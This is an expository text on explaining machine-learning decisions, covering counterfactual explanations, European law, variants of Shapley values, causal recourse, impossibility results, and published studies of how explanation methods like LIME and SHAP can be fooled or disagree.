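An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, barely visible changes to an image lead a classifier to give it an entirely different label. DeepFool, a method for producing such images, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. Wachter and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual by another name, and point out that many techniques from research on adversarial examples can also find counterfactual explanations.

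In practice, counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in how they measure distance and in which inputs the search allows. Most standard adversarial methods make tiny changes to many pixels, which a person could not describe, whereas a counterfactual explanation should change a few features that people recognize. An adversarial image also seems to lie just outside the space of real images. The impossible grade averages and fractional values for race in the law-school experiment are simpler cases of the same problem. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe what real images have in common. Text has a similar problem, since deleting a word can leave a fragment.

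An adversarial example accurately shows that the model's output depends on a detail that should be irrelevant. This is useful to a developer who wants to repair the model, but not to an applicant who wants a loan.

### Choosing among many counterfactuals

Even the small loan model can have more than one closest counterfactual. An applicant with a job and low debt gets the loan, but would have been refused with no job or with high debt. The lender could therefore explain the approval by the job or by the low debt. Each explanation changes one field, so the two counterfactuals are equally close and distance gives no reason to prefer either.

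With numerical features, the choice of counterfactual can depend on the units. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two lenders whose data lead one to treat a year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and the other to treat it as equivalent to $10,000. Suppose both would approve an applicant who had either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. On the $5,000 scale, the extra income is a distance of 1.6 and the extra year a distance of 1, so the lender cites the extra year. On the $10,000 scale, the income is a distance of 0.8, so the lender cites the income. The applicant gets different explanations for the same decision rule, and neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for that person.

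Barocas and colleagues argue that a better measure would be how much money, time or effort a change takes. But this varies from person to person, and a lender could estimate it only by collecting more private information about each applicant. Lenders would also have to consider what else matters in people's lives. For example, someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance may not want to stay in their current job to improve their credit score.

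The purpose of the explanation matters too. US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. To find them, official guidance suggests comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who just passed. This can identify a serious weakness that would be hard to fix, whereas a counterfactual search that measures distance by the difficulty of each change would pass over it in favor of something easier. Barocas and colleagues warn that such a counterfactual could hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race and lead the applicant to believe that the outcome had been under their control.

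These choices give lenders power over what applicants learn. For example, a lender can explain how to qualify for a high-interest loan without mentioning that a different change would have earned a lower rate. Offering several diverse counterfactuals lets applicants choose, but each one reveals more of the model, which companies may want to keep secret. Barocas and colleagues also question whether a changed feature corresponds to anything a person can do, and whether the model will still be the same afterwards. Whether acting on a counterfactual works is a separate, causal question. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who is two years older by the time she has made the recommended change.

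### Counterfactuals and European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and in many cases a right to contest them. It mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and isn't legally binding. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to such an explanation and required only a general overview of how the system worked. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman thought the right did exist, and Selbst and Powles argued that the GDPR's various rights together required explanations in practice.

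Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies provide counterfactuals for both favorable and unfavorable decisions, whether or not the law required it. A loan applicant who learns that a low income led to a refusal can check whether the lender has the right income on file. Otherwise, the applicant might have to check all the data the lender holds.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view of the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. The Court ruled that people in her position have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is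 enough, and the system's complexity does not remove the duty to explain it.

In paragraph 62, the Court added that the Austrian court hearing the case could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent changes in the personal data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the Court did not use the term or require the smallest possible change. It presented this as one option for profiling of this kind, in its reasoning rather than its formal ruling. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. They could not learn this from a counterfactual about income alone, so it may be safer for companies to list the data as well.

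The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, had proposed that the explanation should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, which is closer to an attribution than to a counterfactual. The Court did not adopt the requirement to state the weighting, but it agreed with him about trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information on these grounds must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

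Legal commentators have questioned whether the ruling is practical. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) warns that counterfactual explanations of black-box models may be expensive to produce and still only approximate. The approximation concern applies mainly to minimality, since the company can check validity exactly by running the model once more. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* objects that experts could use the underlying formula to audit the system and help people bring claims. Such an audit might have helped the customer in the Austrian case. According to the Austrian court, the information she received from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. Without independent access to the model, she would have had difficulty verifying a counterfactual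 from the same company.

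## What these explanations say about causes

An applicant who learns that a steady job contributed 40 points to their loan score may conclude that people with steady jobs tend to score higher, that a different answer on the form would have changed the score, or that getting a steady job is a way to get a loan. Each of these conclusions can be true while the others are false.

Suppose half of the lender's past applicants had a steady job (J) and half had low debt (D), independently of each other. Everyone with a steady job also had a long credit history (H), and nobody else did, so J and H always match. The table shows the results for H, which the lender's formula does not use.

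| Claim | Question | Answer for a long credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do applicants who have one score higher? | Yes, 65 on average against 25 |
| Effect on the model | Does changing this field on the form change the score? | No |
| Effect in the world | Would a person who acquired one score higher? | Only if it led to a job or to lower debt |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a value from setting it. E[score | H = 1] is the average score of applicants with a long credit history, which is 65. E[score | do(H = 1)] is the average after someone sets H to 1 for everyone. If this means editing the forms, the result is 45, the average for all applicants. If it means giving people longer credit histories, the formula and the data are not enough to work out the answer. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attributions with causal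 effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

The earlier Shapley calculation compared the applicant with a single reference form. If the analyst uses all past applicants as the reference instead, the starting point is their average score of 45. An applicant with J = D = H = 1 scores 80, which leaves 35 points to divide.

To find the value of a coalition, the analyst now must fill in the absent features from the data. A marginal value function draws them from all applicants, while a conditional value function draws them only from applicants who share the values that are present. If only H is present, half of the forms completed with marginal draws list a steady job, and the average score stays at 45. Conditional draws come from applicants with a long credit history, who all have steady jobs, so the average is 65.

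| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | 45 |
| J | 65 | 65 |
| D | 55 | 55 |
| H | 45 | 65 |
| J and D | 80 | 80 |
| J and H | 65 | 65 |
| D and H | 55 | 80 |
| J, D and H | 80 | 80 |

With marginal draws, J adds 20 points if it comes before D and 25 if it comes after, so the Shapley values are 22.5 for J, 12.5 for D and 0 for H. With conditional draws, whichever of J and H comes second adds nothing, because its value is already known from the first. J adds 20 points in two of the six orders, 25 in one and 0 in the other three, an average of 10.8. H gets the same value even though the model never uses it, and D now gets the most credit, at 13.3.

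This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which applies to the value function rather than the model. H is not a null player, because adding it to the empty coalition raises the conditional value from 45 to 65. If the features are independent, marginal and conditional draws give the same attributions.

### The dispute over the two versions

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's value function as a conditional average, but approximated it with marginal draws by assuming that the features were independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the value function should be defined by marginal draws in the first place. They distinguished a person's real attributes from the numbers that enter the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. An analyst can therefore ask how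 setting a few inputs and leaving the others alone would affect the output. The others then keep their usual joint distribution, which is the one that marginal draws sample from. For this reason, many researchers call marginal Shapley values "interventional" and conditional ones "observational".

On this argument, marginal values support claims about effects on the model, and the analyst needs no causal knowledge about the applicants. But each value averages over many changes and may not match any one of them. J gets 22.5 points, although changing J from 0 to 1 on a form always adds 30 or 50. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with one input, x, and the output 2 − (x − 1)². Across the population, x and the output both average 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2,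 so x has a Shapley value of 2 for that person. Any change to x would lower their output, although the positive value might lead them to raise x further.

Janzing and colleagues also compared both versions on linear models, and the marginal values had smaller errors. But they measured error against each feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is the definition of the marginal value for a linear model, so the result is weak evidence about which version is right.

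The argument for conditional values is that marginal draws create impossible inputs. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, found that marginal draws from census data could combine "never married" with "husband". In the loan data, half of the forms used to calculate the marginal value of J alone describe someone with a steady job and a short credit history, a combination no applicant has. Such inputs are harmless when the formula is known, but a trained model has not been trained on them, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

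A second loan model uses the same formula, but with H in place of J. Because J and H always agree, the two models give every real applicant the same score. Conditional draws use only combinations of J and H that real applicants have, so they give both models identical attributions. Marginal draws give 22.5 points to J in the first model and to H in the second. The models do differ, and the difference would matter if someone with a job and a short history ever applied. However, marginal draws reveal it only by scoring applications that nobody has submitted.

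Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, proposed choosing according to the purpose. For an applicant who wants to know how a bank's model works, they recommend marginal values. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by each type of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This was almost certain to happen, because in a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change in output when a feature moves to its average.

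Chen and colleagues prefer conditional values for scientists who care more about the data than about one model. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. But marginal values did about as well with an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

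Conditional values can also show that a model's predictions depend on a feature its developers left out. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received conditional credit because it was correlated with the inputs. The same calculation could show that a model's predictions depend on a sensitive attribute, such as race, through other features.

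Being true to the data is still not the same as finding causes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a diabetes test that measures blood glucose after the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In their example, 15 percent of patients have diabetes, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0, carbohydrate intake averages 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes. Yet a patient with a glucose reading of 135 has a 66 percent chance of diabetes after an average breakfast and only a 3 percent chance if carbohydrate intake was 85, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates lowering the probability of diabetes. As a description of how to predict diabetes this is correct, but someone looking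 for causes could conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

This is collider bias, a spurious association between two causes that appears when the analyst conditions on their common effect. Martin and Haufe avoid it by setting the other features with Pearl's do-operator instead of conditioning on them, which reduces the attribution for carbohydrates to zero. This requires the analyst to know that breakfast and diabetes affect glucose and not the other way round.

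Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between marginal and conditional values as a catch-22. Marginal values depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any it has learned from, while conditional values require a model of how all the features are related, which is a large statistical problem. Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves H out of the loan example, the conditional values are 22.5 for J and 12.5 for D. With H included, J's value falls to 10.8, and J and H together total only 21.7. Two auditors could therefore report different figures for a sensitive feature in the same model just because one included a duplicate of it.

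Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default. A reader who sees only the label "SHAP values" can't tell which claim the numbers support. Marginal values are better for questions about the model, provided it behaves sensibly on unrealistic inputs. Conditional values suit questions about association, but neither version supports claims about effects in the world.

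### Adding causal knowledge

J and H might always agree because people with steady jobs build up longer credit histories, because employers favor people with long histories, or because both depend on age. The data would look the same in all three cases. To distinguish them, the analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

Frye and colleagues introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which use this causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which features can join. The analyst averages only over orders that put known causes before their effects. The attributions still satisfy every Shapley axiom except symmetry. The analyst doesn't need the whole causal graph, since knowing that one feature comes before another is enough to start.

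*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the feature orders and changes the value function instead. The analyst sets the present features with the do-operator and lets the absent ones respond according to the causal graph. If H causes J, setting H to 1 also gives the applicant a job, but if J causes H, it leaves J unchanged and adds nothing to the score.

| Method | Assumption about J and H | J | D | H |
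|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | none | 22.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | none | 10.8 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
| Asymmetric | J comes first | 21.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | H comes first | 0 | 13.3 | 21.7 |
| Causal | J causes H | 22.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Causal | H causes J | 10.8 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
| Causal | both have a common cause | 22.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the job gets no points, although the formula uses it and ignores H. This is a reasonable answer about root causes, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what the formula contains. Heskes and colleagues' method can report direct and indirect effects separately. If H causes J, all 10.8 points for H are an indirect effect through the job.

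The table shows that adding the duplicate feature H raises D's asymmetric value from 12.5 to 13.3 points if every permitted order has the same weight. This happens because J precedes D in two of the three orders that put J before H. Kumar and colleagues expected that, with asymmetric values, adding a duplicate feature such as H would leave the values of J and D unchanged.

Frye and colleagues tried asymmetric values on a neural network that predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicted several of the later features that the model used. An auditor who looked only at the conditional values could have missed how closely the predictions followed sex. *How important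 are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies the same idea to genetic data.

Heskes and colleagues compared marginal, asymmetric and causal Shapley values on a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. That temperature is low for October and high for December. Marginal values gave almost the same explanation for both days, based mainly on temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, which influences temperature, and causal values divided the credit between season and temperature.

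Asymmetric values can also change sharply when the analyst adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes/no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of one quarter. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and one half, even if the first has no causal effect on the second. Causal Shapley values stay the same, so they are the safer choice when the order is uncertain. Asymmetric values may suit cases where events have a clear order in time.

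Few analysts know the complete causal graph. The software package *shapr* (2025) offers both methods and requires only a partial order of groups of features. For causal values, the user must also state whether the features within each group share a hidden common cause. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead tries to infer the graph from the data, but this cannot work in every case. Data on J and H could not show which causes the other, however much we had, because all three explanations predict the same perfect agreement. An analyst who uses an inferred graph should check whether reversing a doubtful arrow changes the attributions.

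### From a counterfactual to a plan of action

Counterfactual explanations support claims about the model more directly than Shapley values do, because each describes the effect of one specific change, but they are less reliable as advice.

Suppose an applicant has no steady job but low debt (J = 0, D = 1) and scores 30. The nearest counterfactual is the same form with a steady job, which scores 80. The applicant takes a steady job far from home, so they borrow money to buy a car. Their form now shows a job and high debt, which scores 50, and the lender refuses the loan again. The counterfactual was valid, but getting a job did not produce the form it described.

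Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their counterfactuals do not rely on knowledge of the world's causal structure. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, examined what this means for recourse, the actions a person can take to obtain a better decision. They proved that, in general, changing just the features named in a counterfactual produces the described input only if none of them affects any other feature. Otherwise the person must also keep the affected features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. The job seeker would have to avoid the car loan, perhaps by moving closer to work.

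Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest set of actions whose consequences lead to approval, rather than for the closest approved input. In one of their examples, a bank approves applicants whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. A person with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. Ordinary counterfactuals suggest a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people in this example save 30 percent of their salary, plus or minus an amount that depends on the individual. The effect of a raise can then be worked out in three steps:

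1. Infer the individual part from the current data. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so this person has an extra $2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, here $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on salary. Savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which just reaches the threshold. A raise of $10,000 is enough, although the counterfactual that changed only the salary required a raise of $25,000. By Karimi and colleagues' measure, the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the savings directly.

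Ignoring an action's further effects can make advice too demanding as well as ineffective. On a German credit data set, an ordinary counterfactual told a 32-year-old man to wait six years. The causal method told him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. For 50 people with unfavorable predictions, the actions from ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39 percent more effort than those from the causal method with a logistic regression, and 65 percent more with a decision tree. Karimi and colleagues had already proved that their method never requires more effort if the causal model is correct, so the experiment only estimates the size of the reduction. They assumed a causal graph and fitted its equations by linear regression, and nobody carried out the recommended actions.

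The method has heavier data requirements than causal Shapley values. It needs the correct graph and the equations that connect the features, there must be no hidden common causes, and each person's individual part must be recoverable from their data. Someone must also decide which features people can act on. A credit score, for instance, can change through other actions even though nobody can set it directly. A single action may affect several inputs, as when a better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment.

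Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely available, but point out that ordinary counterfactual advice also makes a causal assumption, which is that each feature can change without affecting the others. A lender that cannot defend this assumption can still use a counterfactual to explain the decision, but should not promise that making the suggested changes will lead to approval.

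The gap between effects on the model and effects in the world is often smaller for a language model. A user can edit a prompt directly, and replacing one word does not change the others. Apart from random variation in the output, running the model on the edited prompt shows what the edit does. The gap returns when the prompt describes a person. Changing "unemployed" to "employed" in an applicant's file shows how the model responds to that word, but if the applicant found a job, much else in the file might change too.

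## How a correctly calculated explanation can mislead

An analyst can calculate every Shapley value exactly and still draw a false conclusion about the model. A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still matter, but people often assume otherwise.

### A positive score does not show which way to move

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone. One applicant earns £30,000, and the reference applicant earns £20,000. The table shows two models the lender might be using, both of which follow straight lines between the listed points.

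| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (reference) | 40 | 40 |
| £25,000 | 50 | 70 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| £35,000 | 70 | 50 |

Income is the only feature, so it gets the whole 20-point difference in both models. A £5,000 raise would add 10 points in model A and subtract 10 in model B. The attribution doesn't show which of these would happen.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs of models exist under fairly weak conditions. They first choose how the output should behave near the applicant, for example rising or falling with income, and then choose any attribution at all. They then change the model's outputs away from the applicant until the average over the reference produces that attribution. This works because the attribution of a model's only feature is the output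 for the applicant minus the average over the reference, and the model's behavior near the applicant determines only a small part of that average.

An attribution can also change even though the model's scores for incomes near the applicant's stay the same. If model A gave 80 points for an income of £20,000 but kept its scores from £25,000 upward, the attribution would change from 20 to −20.

The theorem has three conditions:

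- The attribution method satisfies efficiency and a form of additivity. If the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. SHAP meets this condition, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input.
- The feature can vary within some range around its current value, and at least part of the reference lies outside that range.
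- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that bend in this way. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

Under these conditions, a user who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than chance. Suppose the user sees 20 points for income and concludes with probability p that a raise would lower the score. The user is right with probability p if the lender has model B, and with probability 1 − p if the lender has model A. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both exceed one half, however the user interprets the attribution.

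This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often trained models behave like model B. Even in the worst case, the attribution still divides up the difference from the reference. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, for which the user can recover a feature's coefficient by dividing its attribution by the feature's distance from its average. It also doesn't cover yes/no features, such as whether a word is present, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few values.

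Attributions can mislead even when the class of models is restricted. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider simple curves such as ax² − x. Take x = 1 and a reference that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. When a is 1, the output is 0 and the average over the reference is 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64, even though the output is rising with x at that point. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign for about 31 percent of the curves.

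Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the same problem arises in trained models, using five tabular and three image data sets. They trained ten neural networks on each data set and examined 20 test cases per network. For each case, they moved one feature by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attribution would have predicted both which direction gave the higher output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

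SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME and two methods based on gradients at or near the input did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. Both tasks concern small changes, which favors methods that examine only the model's behavior near the input. The tabular results count against using SHAP to predict the effect of a small change. The image results are weaker evidence because the researchers approximated SHAP by covering groups of pixels, then judged it on single pixels.

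The remedy is to make the change and run the model again. One call with an income of £35,000 is enough to distinguish model A from model B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that random queries can answer broader questions with a guarantee if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. In one example, a user wants to know whether the output can change by more than 1 percent when ten features may each move by 5 percent. Roughly 20,000 calls would detect such a change more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of calls needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this approach is best for specific questions.

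### Points for a feature that plays no part

The computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang raise the more basic objection that exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly even when the whole model is known. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two yes/no features, which can be restated as a lender's rule. Every applicant with a guarantor gets 60 points. Applicants without one get 80 points if they have savings and 0 if they don't.

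An applicant has both a guarantor and savings. If the four combinations of having or lacking each are equally common, drawing the missing features from their marginal distribution gives the same value function as drawing them from their conditional distribution.

| Features present | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 50 |
| guarantor | 60 |
| savings | 70 |
| guarantor and savings | 60 |

The guarantor adds 10 points when it comes first and subtracts 10 when it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average, is 0. Savings add 20 points when they come first and nothing when they come second, so their value is 10. Yet the guarantor alone determines this applicant's score of 60, and the savings make no difference to it.

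Marques-Silva and Huang make the complaint precise by defining relevance. A set of features is sufficient if keeping their values fixed guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would end the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Equivalently, it belongs to a minimal set of features that could change the output if their values changed, which connects relevance to counterfactual explanations. In the example, the guarantor is relevant and savings are irrelevant.

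Relevance, like a Shapley value, depends on which output is being explained. If the lender approves scores of 60 or more, either a guarantor or savings is enough for approval. Both features are then relevant to the decision, and each has a Shapley value of one eighth.

The problem also occurs when the output is yes or no. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a function of three yes/no features that returns the second feature if the first is 1 and the third feature if the first is 0. For the input 1, 0, 1, the function returns the second feature, which is 0, so the third feature is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is one eighth.

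With four yes/no features, there are 65,536 possible functions. Marques-Silva (2026) reports in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that in 61.7 percent of them, an irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one for at least one input. But each function has 16 inputs, and in the same count this happens in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of a function and an input, or about 10 percent. Most of these functions look nothing like a model trained on real data, so neither percentage measures how often the problem occurs in practice.

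Correctly calculated Shapley values can mislead because they average over inputs that may be very different from the one being explained. *Explainability is Not a Game* illustrates this with two decision trees that predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The trees make the same prediction for every honors student and differ only for arts students who are not in the honors program. Yet for the same honors student in the sciences, honors status ranks by Shapley value as the least important feature in one tree and the most important in the other.

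One reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant expects a score of 50, and learning about the savings raises that expectation to 70. The savings are given points for this information, even though they cannot affect the score of anyone with a guarantor. Relevance concerns what keeps the output as it is and what could change it. It is also a coarse measure, because unless the analyst sets a tolerance, a feature that could change the score by one point counts as relevant just as one that could change it by 80 does.

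This reply defends the calculation but not the way people often describe it. Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. That is true only if "no influence" means that the feature adds nothing to any coalition. An applicant is more likely to take the phrase to mean that the feature played no part in their own case.

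*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function. A coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the output and 0 if it isn't. The guarantor then gets 1 and savings get 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) presented a prototype of the authors' software, nuSHAP, which estimates these scores by sampling.

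The corrected scores also have limits. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if no sampled input has the same values for those features but a different output. If the sample is sparse, a set may pass only because the sample doesn't include a counterexample.

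Létoffé and colleagues compared the two rankings on eleven data sets, measuring the overlap among the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on a small data set about iris flowers, 0.37 on census data about incomes and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, which is too strong for the iris data. The low figures show that the choice of value function matters a great deal, but they don't show which ranking is more useful.

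### Interchangeable features and retrained models

An explanation that fits one model may no longer fit after retraining. Companies retrain models regularly, and a different random seed can produce a model that predicts equally well but relies on different features. This happens easily when features are strongly correlated.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that a user might want from a ranking of features by their overall importance in a model:

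- **Faithful:** if one feature has a larger attribution than another in the model, it ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

They gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and free of ties if training can produce models that put collinear features in opposite orders. The two earlier loan models, which agreed on every real applicant's score, are a simple case. Marginal Shapley values rank a steady job (J) above a long credit history (H) in one model and H above J in the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the lender switches models. A stable ranking has to contradict one of the models or leave J and H tied. Conditional values produce such a tie.

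The proof's practical importance depends on how often training produces such models. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of them. On a breast-cancer data set, two collinear features changed order in 48 percent of comparisons between two models, close to the 50 percent expected if the features are interchangeable. Such changes should be less common when one feature is more useful.

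How credit is divided between correlated features also depends on the type of model. Lasso regression is the extreme case, because the correlated features it drops get no credit. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, and whichever of two correlated features is chosen first tends to remain the more heavily used. For a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues' basic formula predicts that the first feature will get 5.3 times the attribution of the second. In their experiments, the trees used it only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on their depth, so the formula greatly overstates the effect. A random forest trains its trees independently, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

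Their remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages the absolute SHAP values for each feature. The number of models needed to rank two features reliably is about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between the two features' attributions and σ is its standard deviation across models. With a difference of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5, this comes to 17 models. If the features are truly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough, so DASH gives up completeness and reports a tie.

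The attributions correctly describe the lender's current model, but they don't justify concluding that J matters more than H for lending in general, or that next month's model will also rely on J. If the lender gives applicants the main reasons for a refusal, those reasons may change after retraining even if every decision stays the same. Averaging attributions across models solves this only for questions about the training procedure. An applicant refused by one model needs an explanation of that model, which the average may not describe.

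### When methods disagree

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model and input. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on tabular data, text and images. They measured how many top features two methods shared, and whether the methods gave those features the same order and sign. Disagreement was common, and practitioners had no established way to resolve it. Many relied on a favorite method or a rule of thumb.

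Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods describe different things. For the applicant with J = D = H = 1 in the first loan model, marginal Shapley values rank the job first and conditional values rank low debt first, and both calculations are correct. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a related result by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju that any attribution method that works by altering inputs has some neighborhood of inputs where its explanation does not match the model. Two methods that use different neighborhoods can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

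A majority vote is a poor way to settle disagreements between explanation methods, since several may share the same weakness. It makes more sense to check first whether the methods use the same output and reference, then choose the one that matches the user's question. Because weaknesses can be shared, agreement between methods is also only weak reassurance. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the conditions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, so both could give a positive score to a feature whose increase would lower the output.

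### Deliberate manipulation

A company can exploit these weaknesses to hide discrimination by its model. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, many of which no real person would submit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated on realistic inputs but used a harmless feature when the inputs looked artificial. The explanations therefore described mostly the harmless behavior.

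The researchers tested this on data about reoffending, violent crime and credit. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP, and in nearly all cases it ranked a harmless feature as the most important. The SHAP explanations varied more, and sometimes still attributed a noticeable share of the prediction to the sensitive feature. These explanations correctly described the model's responses to the altered inputs, but those responses were a poor guide to how it treated real people.

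Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, replied that the unrealistic inputs cause the problem. They generated altered inputs that resembled the training data more closely, which made LIME and SHAP harder to deceive. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's older sampling method was the most robust of those they tested. However, realistic sampling also brings the explanation closer to conditional Shapley values, which can be nonzero for features the model never uses.

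A company can also manipulate the reference data without changing the model. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) selected reference data that looked like an ordinary random sample but made a sensitive feature seem less important, reducing its attribution by up to 90 percent in their experiments. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the reference data independently.

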